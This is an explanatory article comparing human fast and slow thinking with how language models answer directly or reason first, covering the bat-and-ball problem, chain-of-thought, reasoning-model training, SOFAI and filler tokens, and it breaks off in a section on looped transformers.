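# Fast and slow thinking in AI systems: how language models switch between quick answers and long reasoning

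## What do "fast" and "slow" thinking mean in people and in language models?

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many of the current models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can either answer at once or first write out their working, sometimes thousands of words of it, and then answer. The second method costs more and takes longer, but it often gives better answers to hard problems in mathematics or programming. Companies sell it under names like "thinking" and "reasoning". Researchers often call the two methods fast and slow thinking, or System 1 and System 2, terms borrowed from psychology.

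### Two kinds of thinking in psychology

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the terms "fast" and "slow" thinking famous with his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from that book, he describes System 1 as automatic and quick, with little effort and no sense of voluntary control. Examples include completing the phrase "bread and…", hearing hostility in a voice and answering 2 + 2. System 2 handles mental work that needs attention, such as calculating 17 × 24. Most people see at once that this is a multiplication problem and that 123 cannot be the result, but the exact answer doesn't come to mind. To get to 408, they have to work through a series of steps while holding the intermediate results in memory. This is a strain, makes the pupils widen, and is unsafe to attempt while turning left into dense traffic.

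In Kahneman's account, System 1 continuously produces impressions. System 2 accepts most of them, and intervenes when something is surprising or System 1 produces no answer. Kahneman warns that the two systems are "fictitious characters". Neither is located in any one part of the brain, and a sentence like "System 2 calculates products" is shorthand for facts about effort and attention.

*Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) gives a stricter definition. Stanovich had introduced the labels System 1 and System 2, but both psychologists later switched to Type 1 and Type 2 processing because the old labels suggest exactly two systems in the brain. Type 2 processing requires working memory, the limited store in which a person briefly holds and manipulates information. It also supports hypothetical thinking, which means keeping a supposition separate from what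 one believes. Type 1 processing is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears, and it makes minimal demands on working memory.

Evans and Stanovich treat speed as a "typical correlate" of the two types of thinking, not as part of this definition. Other correlates include whether the thinking is unconscious or conscious, and whether the answer is biased or correct. Any of these can be missing in a given case. They consider it a fallacy to infer that a quick response came from a Type 1 process, and another to blame Type 1 for every error. Long practice, for example, lets a chess master see a strong move at a glance.

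Because speed is an unreliable sign, psychologists look for other ways to tell the two types of thinking apart. One is to have people judge whether an argument is logically valid while a second task fills up their working memory. In the experiments that Evans and Stanovich review, people under this load more often accepted conclusions they already believed. If the load had only made the task harder, the extra errors should have been random.

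### The bat-and-ball question

The standard example of a quick answer that goes wrong comes from the first question of the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test, in Frederick's *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005). A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat's price is $1.00 higher than the ball's. The question is what the ball costs.

For most people "10 cents" springs to mind. Kahneman and Frederick, in a passage that *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018) quotes, explain the pull by the way $1.10 separates naturally into $1 and 10 cents. But a 10-cent ball and a $1.00 bat differ by only 90 cents. Write *b* for the price of the ball. The bat then costs *b* + 1.00, and the two together give

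*b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2*b* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.05.

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

The algebra is easy, but people still miss it. Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them university students. A third got none of the three questions right, and 17 percent got all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, fewer than half had a perfect score. On the answer sheets he often found "10 cents" crossed out beside "5 cents", and never the reverse, which suggests that the wrong answer usually comes first and that some people then catch it. People who answered 10 cents also thought the question was easier. They guessed that 92 percent of people would solve it, while those who answered correctly guessed 62 percent.

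His best evidence comes from a problem with the same algebra. A banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. People get the right answer (the bagel costs 12 cents) far more often on this problem, because no tempting wrong answer comes to mind and so they calculate. Psychologists still dispute how much of a person's score comes from reflection and how much from skill with numbers.

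### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. An answer of fifty tokens takes fifty forward passes, which must run one after another.

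A language model can process all the tokens in a prompt (the user's question and any instructions) in parallel, because the whole prompt is available from the start. That single pass also produces the first token of the reply. The model then generates the rest one token at a time. This is why adding a page to the question usually adds little to the wait, while adding a page to the answer adds a lot.

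In a standard model, each pass runs through the same stack of layers, however hard the question. The token after "2 + 2 =" gets the same number of layers as the token after "17 × 24 =". However, the model can write more or fewer tokens before it answers. The text it writes to work through a problem first is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and the tokens in it are reasoning tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, defines a reasoning model as one that outputs such a trace. He adds that readers should not take the word "reasoning" literally, just as they should not take "neural network" to mean something that works like a brain.

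The trace adds passes and also lets the model use earlier results, because every token in it becomes part of the input to all later passes. That looks a good deal like working memory, which makes the comparison with psychology more substantial than speed alone would. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, a forum post about human thinking, suggests in its title that slow thinking may be a chain of fast steps with somewhere to keep the intermediate results.

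### One question, two modes

In direct mode, the model has to answer without a separate reasoning trace. For the bat-and-ball question, it has to give a price within the first few tokens, so any algebra has to happen inside the network during those few passes. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a close version of this in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, using 200 variants of the question that each ended with an instruction to answer with just the number. The variants had different objects and prices, so a model could not pass by reciting "5 cents" from memory. For instance, with a total of $2.30 and a difference of $2.00, the tempting answer is 30 cents and the right one is 15.

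The researchers followed two sizes of the open model OLMo3 through pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), mostly stayed with the tempting answer. The larger, with 32 billion, switched between the tempting answer and the right one from one saved version to the next. Wen and colleagues call the right answers "System 2 thinking", but that label goes beyond their evidence, since they observed only which answer the model gave a higher probability. The result does show that a model can sometimes get the question right without any written working.

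In thinking mode, the model writes a reasoning trace before it answers. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) sketches such a trace for the same question. It starts with a statement that the model will go step by step, then gives two equations (the bat equals the ball plus $1, and the two together make $1.10) and ends at 5 cents. A trace like this takes several dozen tokens, compared with perhaps three for a direct answer, and each token requires its own forward pass. The equations are already written when the model produces the price.

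Written steps can still just spell out the tempting wrong answer, though. *Domain-Specialized Tree of Thought through Plug-and-Play Predictors* (2026) describes a method in which a model proposes several lines of reasoning and a small predictor scores them, so that the search can concentrate on the promising ones. Its failure analysis uses the bat-and-ball problem, where one possible line subtracts $1.00 from $1.10 and concludes that the ball costs 10 cents. Because that line is fluent, the predictor may score it highly, and the search may settle on it before the model has tried the algebra.

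### From a prompting trick to a standard setting

Language models wrote out intermediate steps well before anyone marketed the result as "thinking". The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) traces the idea to Nye and colleagues, who had models write intermediate computations on "scratchpads", mainly for work with computer programs. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) presented the version that caught on, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They changed only the prompt, which now showed a few worked examples with the steps written out. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when given ordinary examples, but when given worked examples it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

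On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, this more than doubled the scores of the largest models. On problems that need a single step, it helped little or lowered scores. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than they did without the steps. A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer also produced large gains, without any worked examples.

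Developers then trained models to do this without prompting. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made reasoning models popular, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1*. The method relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. A computer can check mathematics by comparing the final number with the known answer, and programming by running the code on test cases. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains. Attempts that kept the working and the answer in separately marked parts earned a second reward.

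For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and the algorithm scored every attempt against the rest of its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

where *r*ᵢ is the reward of attempt *i*. Suppose four of the sixteen are correct, and leave the format reward aside. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers that of the others. If all sixteen succeed or all fail, the question teaches the model nothing.

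The reward did not depend on the content or length of the working. Even so, the traces of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained only in this way, grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Late in training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

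Early reasoning models always wrote a reasoning trace, even for a greeting. During 2025, companies released hybrid reasoning models, which can either answer directly or reason first. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen3 were among the first. Developers then added effort levels, such as low, medium and high, and trained models to adjust how much they reason and act before finishing. These levels were routine by July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, and Raschka counts roughly five or six effort settings for each.

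### Three things called "slow"

People who call a model slow may mean that it makes the user wait longer, does more computation, or reaches its answer by a different kind of process. In the bat-and-ball trace all three occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

Waiting time depends on more than how much work the model does. The same reasoning trace takes longer to generate on an older chip or a crowded server. Waiting time can also fall while the amount of work stays about the same. According to Raschka, GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultra setting uses a similar effort level to its Max setting but finishes sooner because it splits the task among four subagents.

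A model's computation doesn't always appear as text. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) presents a small model that can repeat an internal step a variable number of times. It used about 2.8 steps on average for "The capital of France is" and 8.4 for the harder-looking bat-and-ball question, without writing a longer trace. Its developers picked these prompts by hand to illustrate the range, and they caution against reading human-like reasoning into the results.

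A different kind of process is the hardest of these to establish, because neither response time nor token count can detect it. Even in people, speed is an unreliable guide, since Evans and Stanovich point out that deliberate, Type 2 thinking can be slow and careful or quick and casual. Wei and colleagues ran an early test on language models. They had models write a row of dots before the answer, with as many dots as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem. The dots gave the model extra tokens without useful content, and accuracy stayed about the same as with no working at all. Writing the steps after the answer did no better. In those models, the gain came from writing useful steps before the answer, and extra passes through the model alone did not produce it. However, nobody had trained the models to use the dots, so the experiment leaves open whether a model could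 learn to.

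## How well does the two-systems theory describe language models?

AI researchers first applied the two-systems theory to the two main traditions of AI, before language models had a thinking mode. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020) looked to psychology for abilities that AI still lacked, such as common sense and adapting to new situations. They drew a "very loose parallel" between System 1 and machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from data, and between System 2 and symbolic AI, in which a program applies explicit rules or searches through possible plans. They also noted that the parallel fails in places. For example, human System 1 has a basic grasp of cause and effect, which they did not see in machine learning.

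### SOFAI, a design with fast and slow solvers

Members of the same group, many of them at IBM, turned the idea into a design called SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI". Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021) describe it in a second paper titled *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*. A fast solver tries every problem first. It relies on past experience, takes the same time however large the problem is, and gives a confidence level with its answer. Slow solvers reason about the particular problem, and run only when a third part, the metacognitive module, calls them. (Metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking.)

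The module starts with a quick check. It accepts the fast answer if there is too little time or memory for anything more, or if the confidence is high enough for the reward at stake. Otherwise it compares costs and benefits, and calls a slow solver only if

expected reward of the slow solver − expected reward of the fast answer > expected cost of running the slow solver.

The designers multiply the fast answer's estimated value by the confidence to get its expected reward. If the value is 10 and the confidence is 0.6, the expected reward is 6. A slow solver with an expected reward of 9 would add 3, so it is worth running if the penalty for running it is 2. If the confidence were 0.8, the slow solver would add only 1, so the system would keep the fast answer.

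Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues don't assume that slow solvers are always better. A fast solver may come to outperform the slow one on familiar tasks, much as people read their own language automatically after years of practice. *Dual Process Motion Planning* (2026) still uses this design, and describes how the slow solver's solutions can improve the fast solver so that the system needs computationally intensive reasoning less often.

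### How the labels moved to language models

When reasoning models arrived, researchers changed how they applied the distinction between System 1 and System 2. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in the survey *From System 1 to System 2*, treat ordinary language models as fast, intuitive decision-makers and models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as close imitations of System 2. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) makes the same division and identifies slow reasoning with an explicit reasoning trace.

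Under the older parallel, though, DeepSeek-R1 belongs with System 1, because it is a neural network that learned from data. Some researchers still put all language models in System 1. Sun (2024) argues in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* that language models correspond to human intuition and instinct, and that a full model of the mind also needs explicit, symbolic processes. So a reasoning trace can count as System 2 thinking under one definition and as the product of a System 1 machine under the other.

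### Trick questions for people and GPT models

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gave successive OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. The models had probably seen the famous originals in training, so the researchers prepared 200 new ones:

- Fifty copy the structure of the bat-and-ball question.
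- Fifty ask, for instance, how long 4 people need to tailor 4 jackets if 7 people tailor 7 jackets in 7 hours. The tempting answer is 4 hours and the right one is 7.
- Fifty involve doubling. A colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, so the cave is half full on day 59, not day 30.
- Fifty are "semantic illusions", which hide a false assumption. One asks where on their bodies whales have their gills.

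The researchers also analysed answers from 455 people, each of whom got one question of each kind. They sorted wrong answers into "intuitive" ones, which fell for the trap, and "atypical" ones, which were wrong in some other way. The earliest models mostly gave atypical answers (GPT-1 answered one doubling question with "a lot"). Larger models understood the questions better and fell for the traps more often. These are the results for the first three kinds of question, in percent:

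| Who answered | Correct | Intuitive | Atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 55 | 7 |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| GPT-3-davinci-003, told to use algebra | 28 | 29 | 43 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 26 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-4, told not to explain | 88 | 10 | 2 |

The ChatGPT models wrote out steps in most of their answers, which suggested that the steps explained their success. The two rows with special instructions show tests of this explanation. Telling GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra made it write steps every time. Its intuitive answers fell by 51 percentage points, but its correct answers rose by less than half that amount.

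Forbidding the models to write out steps did surprisingly little harm to their accuracy. ChatGPT-4 still got 88 percent right, more than twice the share people got right, and the change for ChatGPT-3.5 was not statistically significant. ChatGPT-4 also detected 88 percent of the semantic illusions, compared with 26 percent for people, mostly without writing any steps.

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that the later models have "well-developed intuitions". A model can get such an intuition by learning a shortcut. In a bat-and-ball question, the answer is always the total minus the difference, divided by two. In a doubling question, it is the total time minus one. GPT-3-davinci-003's accuracy rose from 12 to 92 percent on doubling questions after the researchers put seven solved examples in the prompt, and from 0 to about 78 percent on bat-and-ball questions after thirty. The ChatGPT models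 may have learned the same shortcuts in training. That explanation works less well for the semantic illusions, which have no common formula.

The experiment does not show what kind of process produced the answers. Hagendorff and colleagues attribute the intuitive answers to a System 1-like process because they think the models have no mechanism for any other kind. Kosinski says in Reese's *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (2023) that the models have no "internal reasoning loops". This argument is based on how the network is built, and it leaves open how much a network can work out in a single forward pass.

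### Training a model to be intuitive or deliberate

Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, changed the models themselves instead of the instructions. They made a set of 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive and a deliberate answer, based on ten mental shortcuts that Kahneman describes. One question is whether a fasting diet is effective. The intuitive answer is that it obviously is, since celebrities swear by it and are in great shape. The deliberate answer is that it depends on scientific evidence and the person's health. An expert wrote one example for each shortcut, GPT-4o produced the rest, and the expert revised about a fifth of them. The deliberate answers were much longer at first, so the researchers adjusted the lengths to averages of 82 and 84 tokens.

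They then trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to prefer one kind of answer over the other, and tested them on ten sets of questions that had nothing to do with the training data. With one of the two training methods, called DPO, Llama scored as follows (percent correct):

| Test | Original model | Trained on intuitive answers | Trained on deliberate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
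| AddSub (arithmetic) | 82.5 | 80.8 | 89.9 |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 90.7 | 77.2 | 94.4 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.4 |
| Last letters (symbols) | 84.0 | 83.8 | 86.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.4 | 72.8 | 71.4 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 67.6 | 68.2 | 60.9 |

Deliberate training helped with arithmetic, while intuitive training had a small advantage in common sense. The arithmetic result is stronger, because the intuitive model beat the original by less than 1.5 points on both common-sense tests. The large gap between the two trained models on StrategyQA arose because the deliberate model scored below the original, and that drop almost disappeared for Llama when the researchers used the other training method, SimPO.

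It is also unclear whether the training taught a way of thinking or a way of writing. The intuitive answers used in training are confident and a little careless, and the deliberate ones are full of conditions. After training, the deliberate models used more words such as "might" and gave lower probabilities to their own tokens. Ziabari and colleagues compare this to human deliberation, but a model that had only copied the style would do the same. The deliberate models also wrote more when they reviewed their first answer, so they had more tokens to work with.

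### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

**Working memory** is the best match, because a model can reuse the intermediate results in its trace. Hagendorff and colleagues compare a model's context (the prompt and whatever the model has written so far) to the notepad a person uses to do mathematics. Unlike human working memory, which a second task can crowd out, a context can hold thousands of words exactly as written. Direct mode also has a context, which contains the question, so the modes differ only in what the model adds to it.

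**Automaticity** doesn't separate quick answers from long reasoning, because every token in both comes from the same kind of forward pass. A reasoning trace is therefore a long series of automatic steps, but Hagendorff and colleagues take their experiments with and without written steps as evidence that it can serve as a System 2 process. Human slow thinking may also be a chain of fast steps, as the forum post on working memory suggests. People and models differ more clearly in who controls the switch between fast and slow thinking. People can't stop "10 cents" from coming to mind, while a company can make its model write a trace for every request or for none.

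**Effort** in a language model resembles human effort mainly in that thinking mode uses more computing, just as multiplying in one's head takes more mental work. In Evans and Stanovich's theory, people often settle for their first answer because they dislike this strain. A model has no such reluctance unless training produces it. DeepSeek's reward for correct answers, for instance, was the same for short and long traces. People can also handle only one hard problem at a time, whereas a company can run many copies of a model at once. Booch and colleagues asked whether the human limit was "a bug or a feature" that machines should copy.

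**One network produces both modes** in a hybrid reasoning model, whereas SOFAI has separate solvers. Using a single network doesn't by itself contradict the theory, because neither Kahneman nor Evans and Stanovich claim that the brain has two separate machines. But Evans and Stanovich do claim that the two types of processing differ in kind. A hybrid model uses the same weights and the same sort of forward pass in both modes, so a difference in kind would have to come from how the model uses what it has written.

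**Fast answers can be sound.** Many people get trick questions right at the first attempt, and psychologists have had to revise the two-systems theory to account for this. The theory therefore doesn't require System 1 to be wrong and System 2 to be right, so ChatGPT-4's ability to answer correctly without writing out steps is not a clear mismatch.

### The dispute within psychology

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, criticises an assumption of the usual theory that he calls exclusivity. It holds that people reach the tempting answer to a trick question by intuition and can reach the right one only by deliberation. If so, people who get the bat-and-ball question right should first think "10 cents" and then correct themselves.

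Psychologists test this by asking people to answer the same problem twice. People first answer as fast as they can, against a deadline and often while memorising something else. Then they see the problem again and can take as long as they like. Most people who end up with the right answer had already given it the first time. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* interprets the research the same way. People sometimes correct themselves, as the crossed-out answers on Frederick's test sheets show, but De Neys considers this the exception.

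He also cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, in which limiting deliberation cut accuracy on a range of such problems from 62 to 52 percent. Deliberation helped, but people still reached most of the right answers without it. ChatGPT-4's modest drop in accuracy when it could not write out steps looks similar. De Neys concedes that no experiment can completely rule out a little deliberation before the first answer.

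Exclusivity also makes it hard to explain how people know when to stop and think. According to the usual account, System 2 starts when the intuitive answer conflicts with the deliberate one. But to detect that conflict, System 2 must already have worked out the deliberate answer. Running both systems all the time would avoid the paradox, but people would then deliberate over every trivial question.

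De Neys's solution is that intuition can produce both answers, and that a close contest between them triggers deliberation. Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, and the uncertainty is

*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|,

where *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the two strengths. Deliberation begins when *U* rises above a threshold. Take a threshold of 0.75 and a tempting answer with a strength of 0.8. For someone whose intuition for the right answer is weak, say 0.3, *U* is 0.5, and that person gives the tempting answer without further thought. For someone with more practice in such problems, the right answer might have a strength of 0.7. *U* is then 0.9, and this person stops to think. Deliberation changes the two strengths, for example by suppressing one answer, and ends when *U* falls below the threshold again. It doesn't always lead to the right answer, because people may use the time to find reasons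 for the wrong one.

The journal published 34 commentaries with the article. In *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, Newman and Thompson (2023) reply that dual-process theorists had abandoned exclusivity long before. They also see De Neys's uncertainty as close to an existing idea, the "feeling of rightness" that accompanies an answer. Another objection is that some people work out the answer to an unfamiliar puzzle, which the formula doesn't predict. If a person has never met anything like the bat-and-ball question, only the tempting answer should come to mind. If that answer has a strength of 0.8 and no rival, *U* is just 0.2, so the formula predicts no deliberation. Other commentators accept that intuition can produce both answers but suggest that choosing the right one may still take deliberation.

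Some psychologists reject the two-way division. *Two is not always better than one*, by Keren and Schul (2009), challenges the idea that differences in speed, effort and consciousness line up to form two types of thinking. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) summarises their point, a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. Melnikoff and Bargh also criticise the division in *The mythical number two* (2018). Others think intuition and deliberation differ only in degree.

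Ziabari and colleagues also trained seven models on different mixtures of intuitive and deliberate answers, and accuracy changed smoothly as the mixture shifted from one type to the other. This may be only weak evidence for a difference of degree, because a gradual change in the training data would probably produce a gradual change in behaviour whether or not there were two distinct processes underneath.

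De Neys's model fits language models better than the older theory in one respect, because the tempting answer and the right one can compete as possible next tokens before the language model has written anything. But in ordinary direct mode, similar probabilities for the two answers have no further effect unless a developer has built something that reacts to the uncertainty.

### What the analogy is good for

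Some defenders of the analogy think the correspondence is real. Sun points to an experiment by Dasgupta and colleagues in which a language model reasoned more accurately when the logical conclusion was also believable. People show the same bias, especially when a second task occupies their working memory. Sun's version of the theory distinguishes the two kinds of process by how they represent information (as explicit symbols or as patterns spread across a network) and by how precise they are. It doesn't depend on speed, so it avoids one common objection.

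Riedmiller (2025), in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, argues from computational complexity theory that neural networks need a separate System 2 component to behave intelligently. Part of the motivation is that language models failed at formal reasoning, but that evidence has weakened a good deal. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, became good at competition mathematics without a symbolic reasoner.

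A more modest defence of the theory is that it suggests useful designs, whether or not machines and people work alike. Gronchi and Perini (2024), in *Dual-process theories of thought as potential architectures for developing neuro-symbolic AI models*, treat psychologists' rival theories as possible designs. The slow process can follow the fast one, run alongside it, or start only when a lightweight monitor detects a conflict. They found no AI system that used the third design and suggested trying it. They want to use psychology only as inspiration, because a theory of human thought also has to predict human mistakes, which engineers don't want to copy.

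The best evidence for this view comes from *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), which rebuilt SOFAI with language models. The fast solver was Granite 3.3 (8 billion parameters) in direct mode, and the slow solver was a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size. After each fast attempt, a checking program listed the mistakes and the fast model tried again, up to 15 times. If it still failed or stopped improving, the slow model took over.

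One task was to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. On networks of 25 points, the combined system solved 42 percent and the reasoning model alone solved 2 percent. The other task was to repair a bug in a short program. The combined system fixed 70 percent of the Python programs and 73 percent of the C++ programs, compared with 37 and 40 percent for the reasoning model alone.

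Much of this advantage probably comes from the checker, which could identify exactly which connected points shared a colour, or run the program on hidden tests and return a failing case. The reasoning model on its own got no such feedback. Few everyday requests come with a perfect checker, so the same design would have less feedback to use when someone asks for advice or an essay.

In the same experiment, showing the slow model the fast model's failed attempts helped it repair programs but made it worse at colouring networks, a difference that the two-systems theory does not predict. Khandelwal and colleagues suspect that a failed attempt helps when only a small part needs fixing, but distracts the model when the whole solution may have to change.

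Engineers could have reached some of these designs without psychology. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues mention algorithm portfolio selection, an established technique in which a program chooses among several solvers for each problem. They argue that SOFAI differs because its fast solver always goes first, and the system can use that answer and the solver's confidence in it when deciding whether to use a slow one.

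## How does a model spend more computation on a harder problem?

Because a standard language model runs every token through the same layers, it has to write more tokens to do more work on a hard question. Researchers have also found ways to make a model do more computation without writing out readable reasoning, so the length of a reply can be a poor measure of how much computation produced it.

### Serial depth

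Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token and passes the result to the next layer. A layer can combine what the previous layer computed for different tokens, but it can't use its own output, so a step that depends on an earlier result has to happen in a later layer. Serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another before the answer.

Take a model with 60 layers. If it answers at once, the first token of the answer has a serial depth of 60 layer steps. A longer prompt gives the model more to work on in parallel but no more layers. If the model first writes 1,000 reasoning tokens, it can use up to

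1,000 × 60 = 60,000

serial layer steps before it starts the answer.

Each step can build on earlier ones because each written token feeds the next pass. After the last layer, layer 60, the software picks a token, which enters the next pass at layer 1. In an ordinary model, this is the only way for a result from a late layer to reach an early one. Later passes can also look up the internal results of earlier passes, but each layer can only use results from the layer below it. For example, layer 30 can use what layer 29 computed for previous tokens, but not what layer 60 computed.

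The figure of 60,000 is an upper limit, because many tokens in a trace are ordinary phrasing that contributes little to the calculation. A token chosen from 100,000 options also carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the layer that produced it works with thousands of numbers. A model therefore has to write out any intermediate result it needs later.

### A problem that outgrows any fixed depth

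Theorists study this limit with circuits. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input. The circuits may get wider as the input grows, within limits, and their units can do simple counting, such as checking whether most of their inputs are on. Almost all current language models use a network design called the transformer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) explains that earlier work had proved that a transformer without reasoning tokens can solve only problems in TC0, which can be split into many parts and worked on in parallel.

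Composing a long list of permutations (rearrangements) is a standard example of a problem outside TC0. Picture five balls in a row, A B C D E, and a list of instructions:

- Swap the first and third balls. The row is now C B A D E.
- Move the last ball to the front. The row is now E C B A D.
- Swap the second and fourth balls. The row is now E A B C D.

The task is to give the row after the last instruction. The proof that TC0 circuits can't do this for lists of every length relies on the standard assumption that TC0 is smaller than a neighbouring class of circuits whose depth grows slowly with the input's length.

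A reasoning trace makes the task easy because the model can write down the row after each instruction. Each new row then depends only on the previous row and one instruction. A list of 1,000 instructions needs a trace of about 5,000 letters, and a list of 2,000 needs twice as many. The trace can grow with the problem even though the number of layers is fixed.

The theorem does not settle whether a 60-layer model could handle 1,000 instructions at once, though any fixed number of layers is too few for a long enough list. In principle, the model could combine the instructions in pairs, then combine those results in pairs, and so on, reducing them to a single rearrangement in ten rounds. Those rounds might fit into 60 layers if training had produced a way to do it.

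Even two steps can be hard to fit into one pass. To answer "When was Obama's wife born?", a model has to recall whom Obama married and then when she was born. A commenter on the forum post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* who tested such questions reports that models do much better when they can write down the intermediate name. The post's discussion suggests this is because, in a single pass, the layers that find the wife have to come before the layers that find her birthday. Once the model has written "Michelle Obama", the next pass starts again from the first layer, so the order of those layers no longer matters.

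### Filler tokens

If extra passes are useful, a model might benefit from writing anything before its answer. Writing rows of dots didn't help the models that Wei and colleagues tested, but nobody had trained those models to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues trained a very small Llama model, with 34 million parameters and four layers, to use them.

In their main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of multi-digit entries and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit. Only the last digit of each sum matters, so 10 counts as zero. In the list 05, 75, 22 and 13, the last three entries work because their first digits add up to 10 (7 + 2 + 1) and so do their second digits (5 + 2 + 3).

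A model can solve this in parallel by checking a different pair at each dot. At one dot, a layer adds 22 and 13 to get 35. The next layer searches the list for an entry that completes the sum and finds 75. The same two layers check all the other pairs at the other dots. To answer, the model then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot.

The small model reached 100 percent accuracy with dots. Without them, its accuracy stayed low even after five times as many training steps, and the gap widened as the lists grew to 12 entries. So the content of the extra tokens was not essential for this task. But the model learned to use the dots only when its training included worked examples with steps that could be done in parallel. It did not learn to use them from examples in which later steps depended on earlier results, which is how people usually write out their reasoning.

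Adding dots also doesn't let a transformer solve problems outside TC0. A dot carries no information from the top layer back to the bottom one, because it is the same whatever the model has computed. The forum post on filler tokens compares them to making the layers larger, while written reasoning amounts to adding more layers. On the five-ball problem, a row of dots could help a model combine many pairs of instructions at once, but it would not give the model more rounds of combining.

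Extra width can sometimes reduce the depth a model needs, as a reply to the same post points out, because a step may take fewer layers if the model can spread the work over many positions. A model can also prepare for several possibilities before it has the information to choose between them. If a user lists several capital cities and then asks which country the second one is in, the model has probably identified each city's country while reading the list.

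Pfau and colleagues expected language models of the time to gain little from filler tokens, and tests of Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had found no benefit. Newer models do benefit. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models 907 fairly easy competition problems and made them answer immediately with a number. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45 percent right. With the numbers 1 to 300 added after the problem, its score rose to 51 percent. Rows of dots, 300 words of "lorem ipsum" placeholder text, and stating the problem five times all worked about as well.

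The gains were larger on pure arithmetic, but they varied a good deal between models (percent correct):

| Model | Problem only | With counting to 100 | Problem stated 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.2 | 14.3 |

Repetition was more reliable than counting, which made Gemini 3 Pro much worse. Some other models benefited less when the count was very long. Greenblatt also could not rule out that the extra tokens help only with arithmetic, since even the word problems contained a lot of it.

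Written reasoning helped far more than filler. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6 percent of the competition problems with up to 12,000 reasoning tokens, so filler closed only about an eighth of the gap in accuracy between answering immediately and reasoning first. We would expect part of this difference from the theory, because reasoning adds serial depth and filler doesn't. But reasoning also lets the model check its work and try another approach, and Greenblatt's test doesn't separate these benefits.

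### Looped transformers

A looped transformer adds depth by running some of its layers several times for each token. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) gives the basic design:

*h*₀ = the input, *h*ᵣ = *f*(*h*ᵣ₋₁) for *r* = 1, …, *R*,

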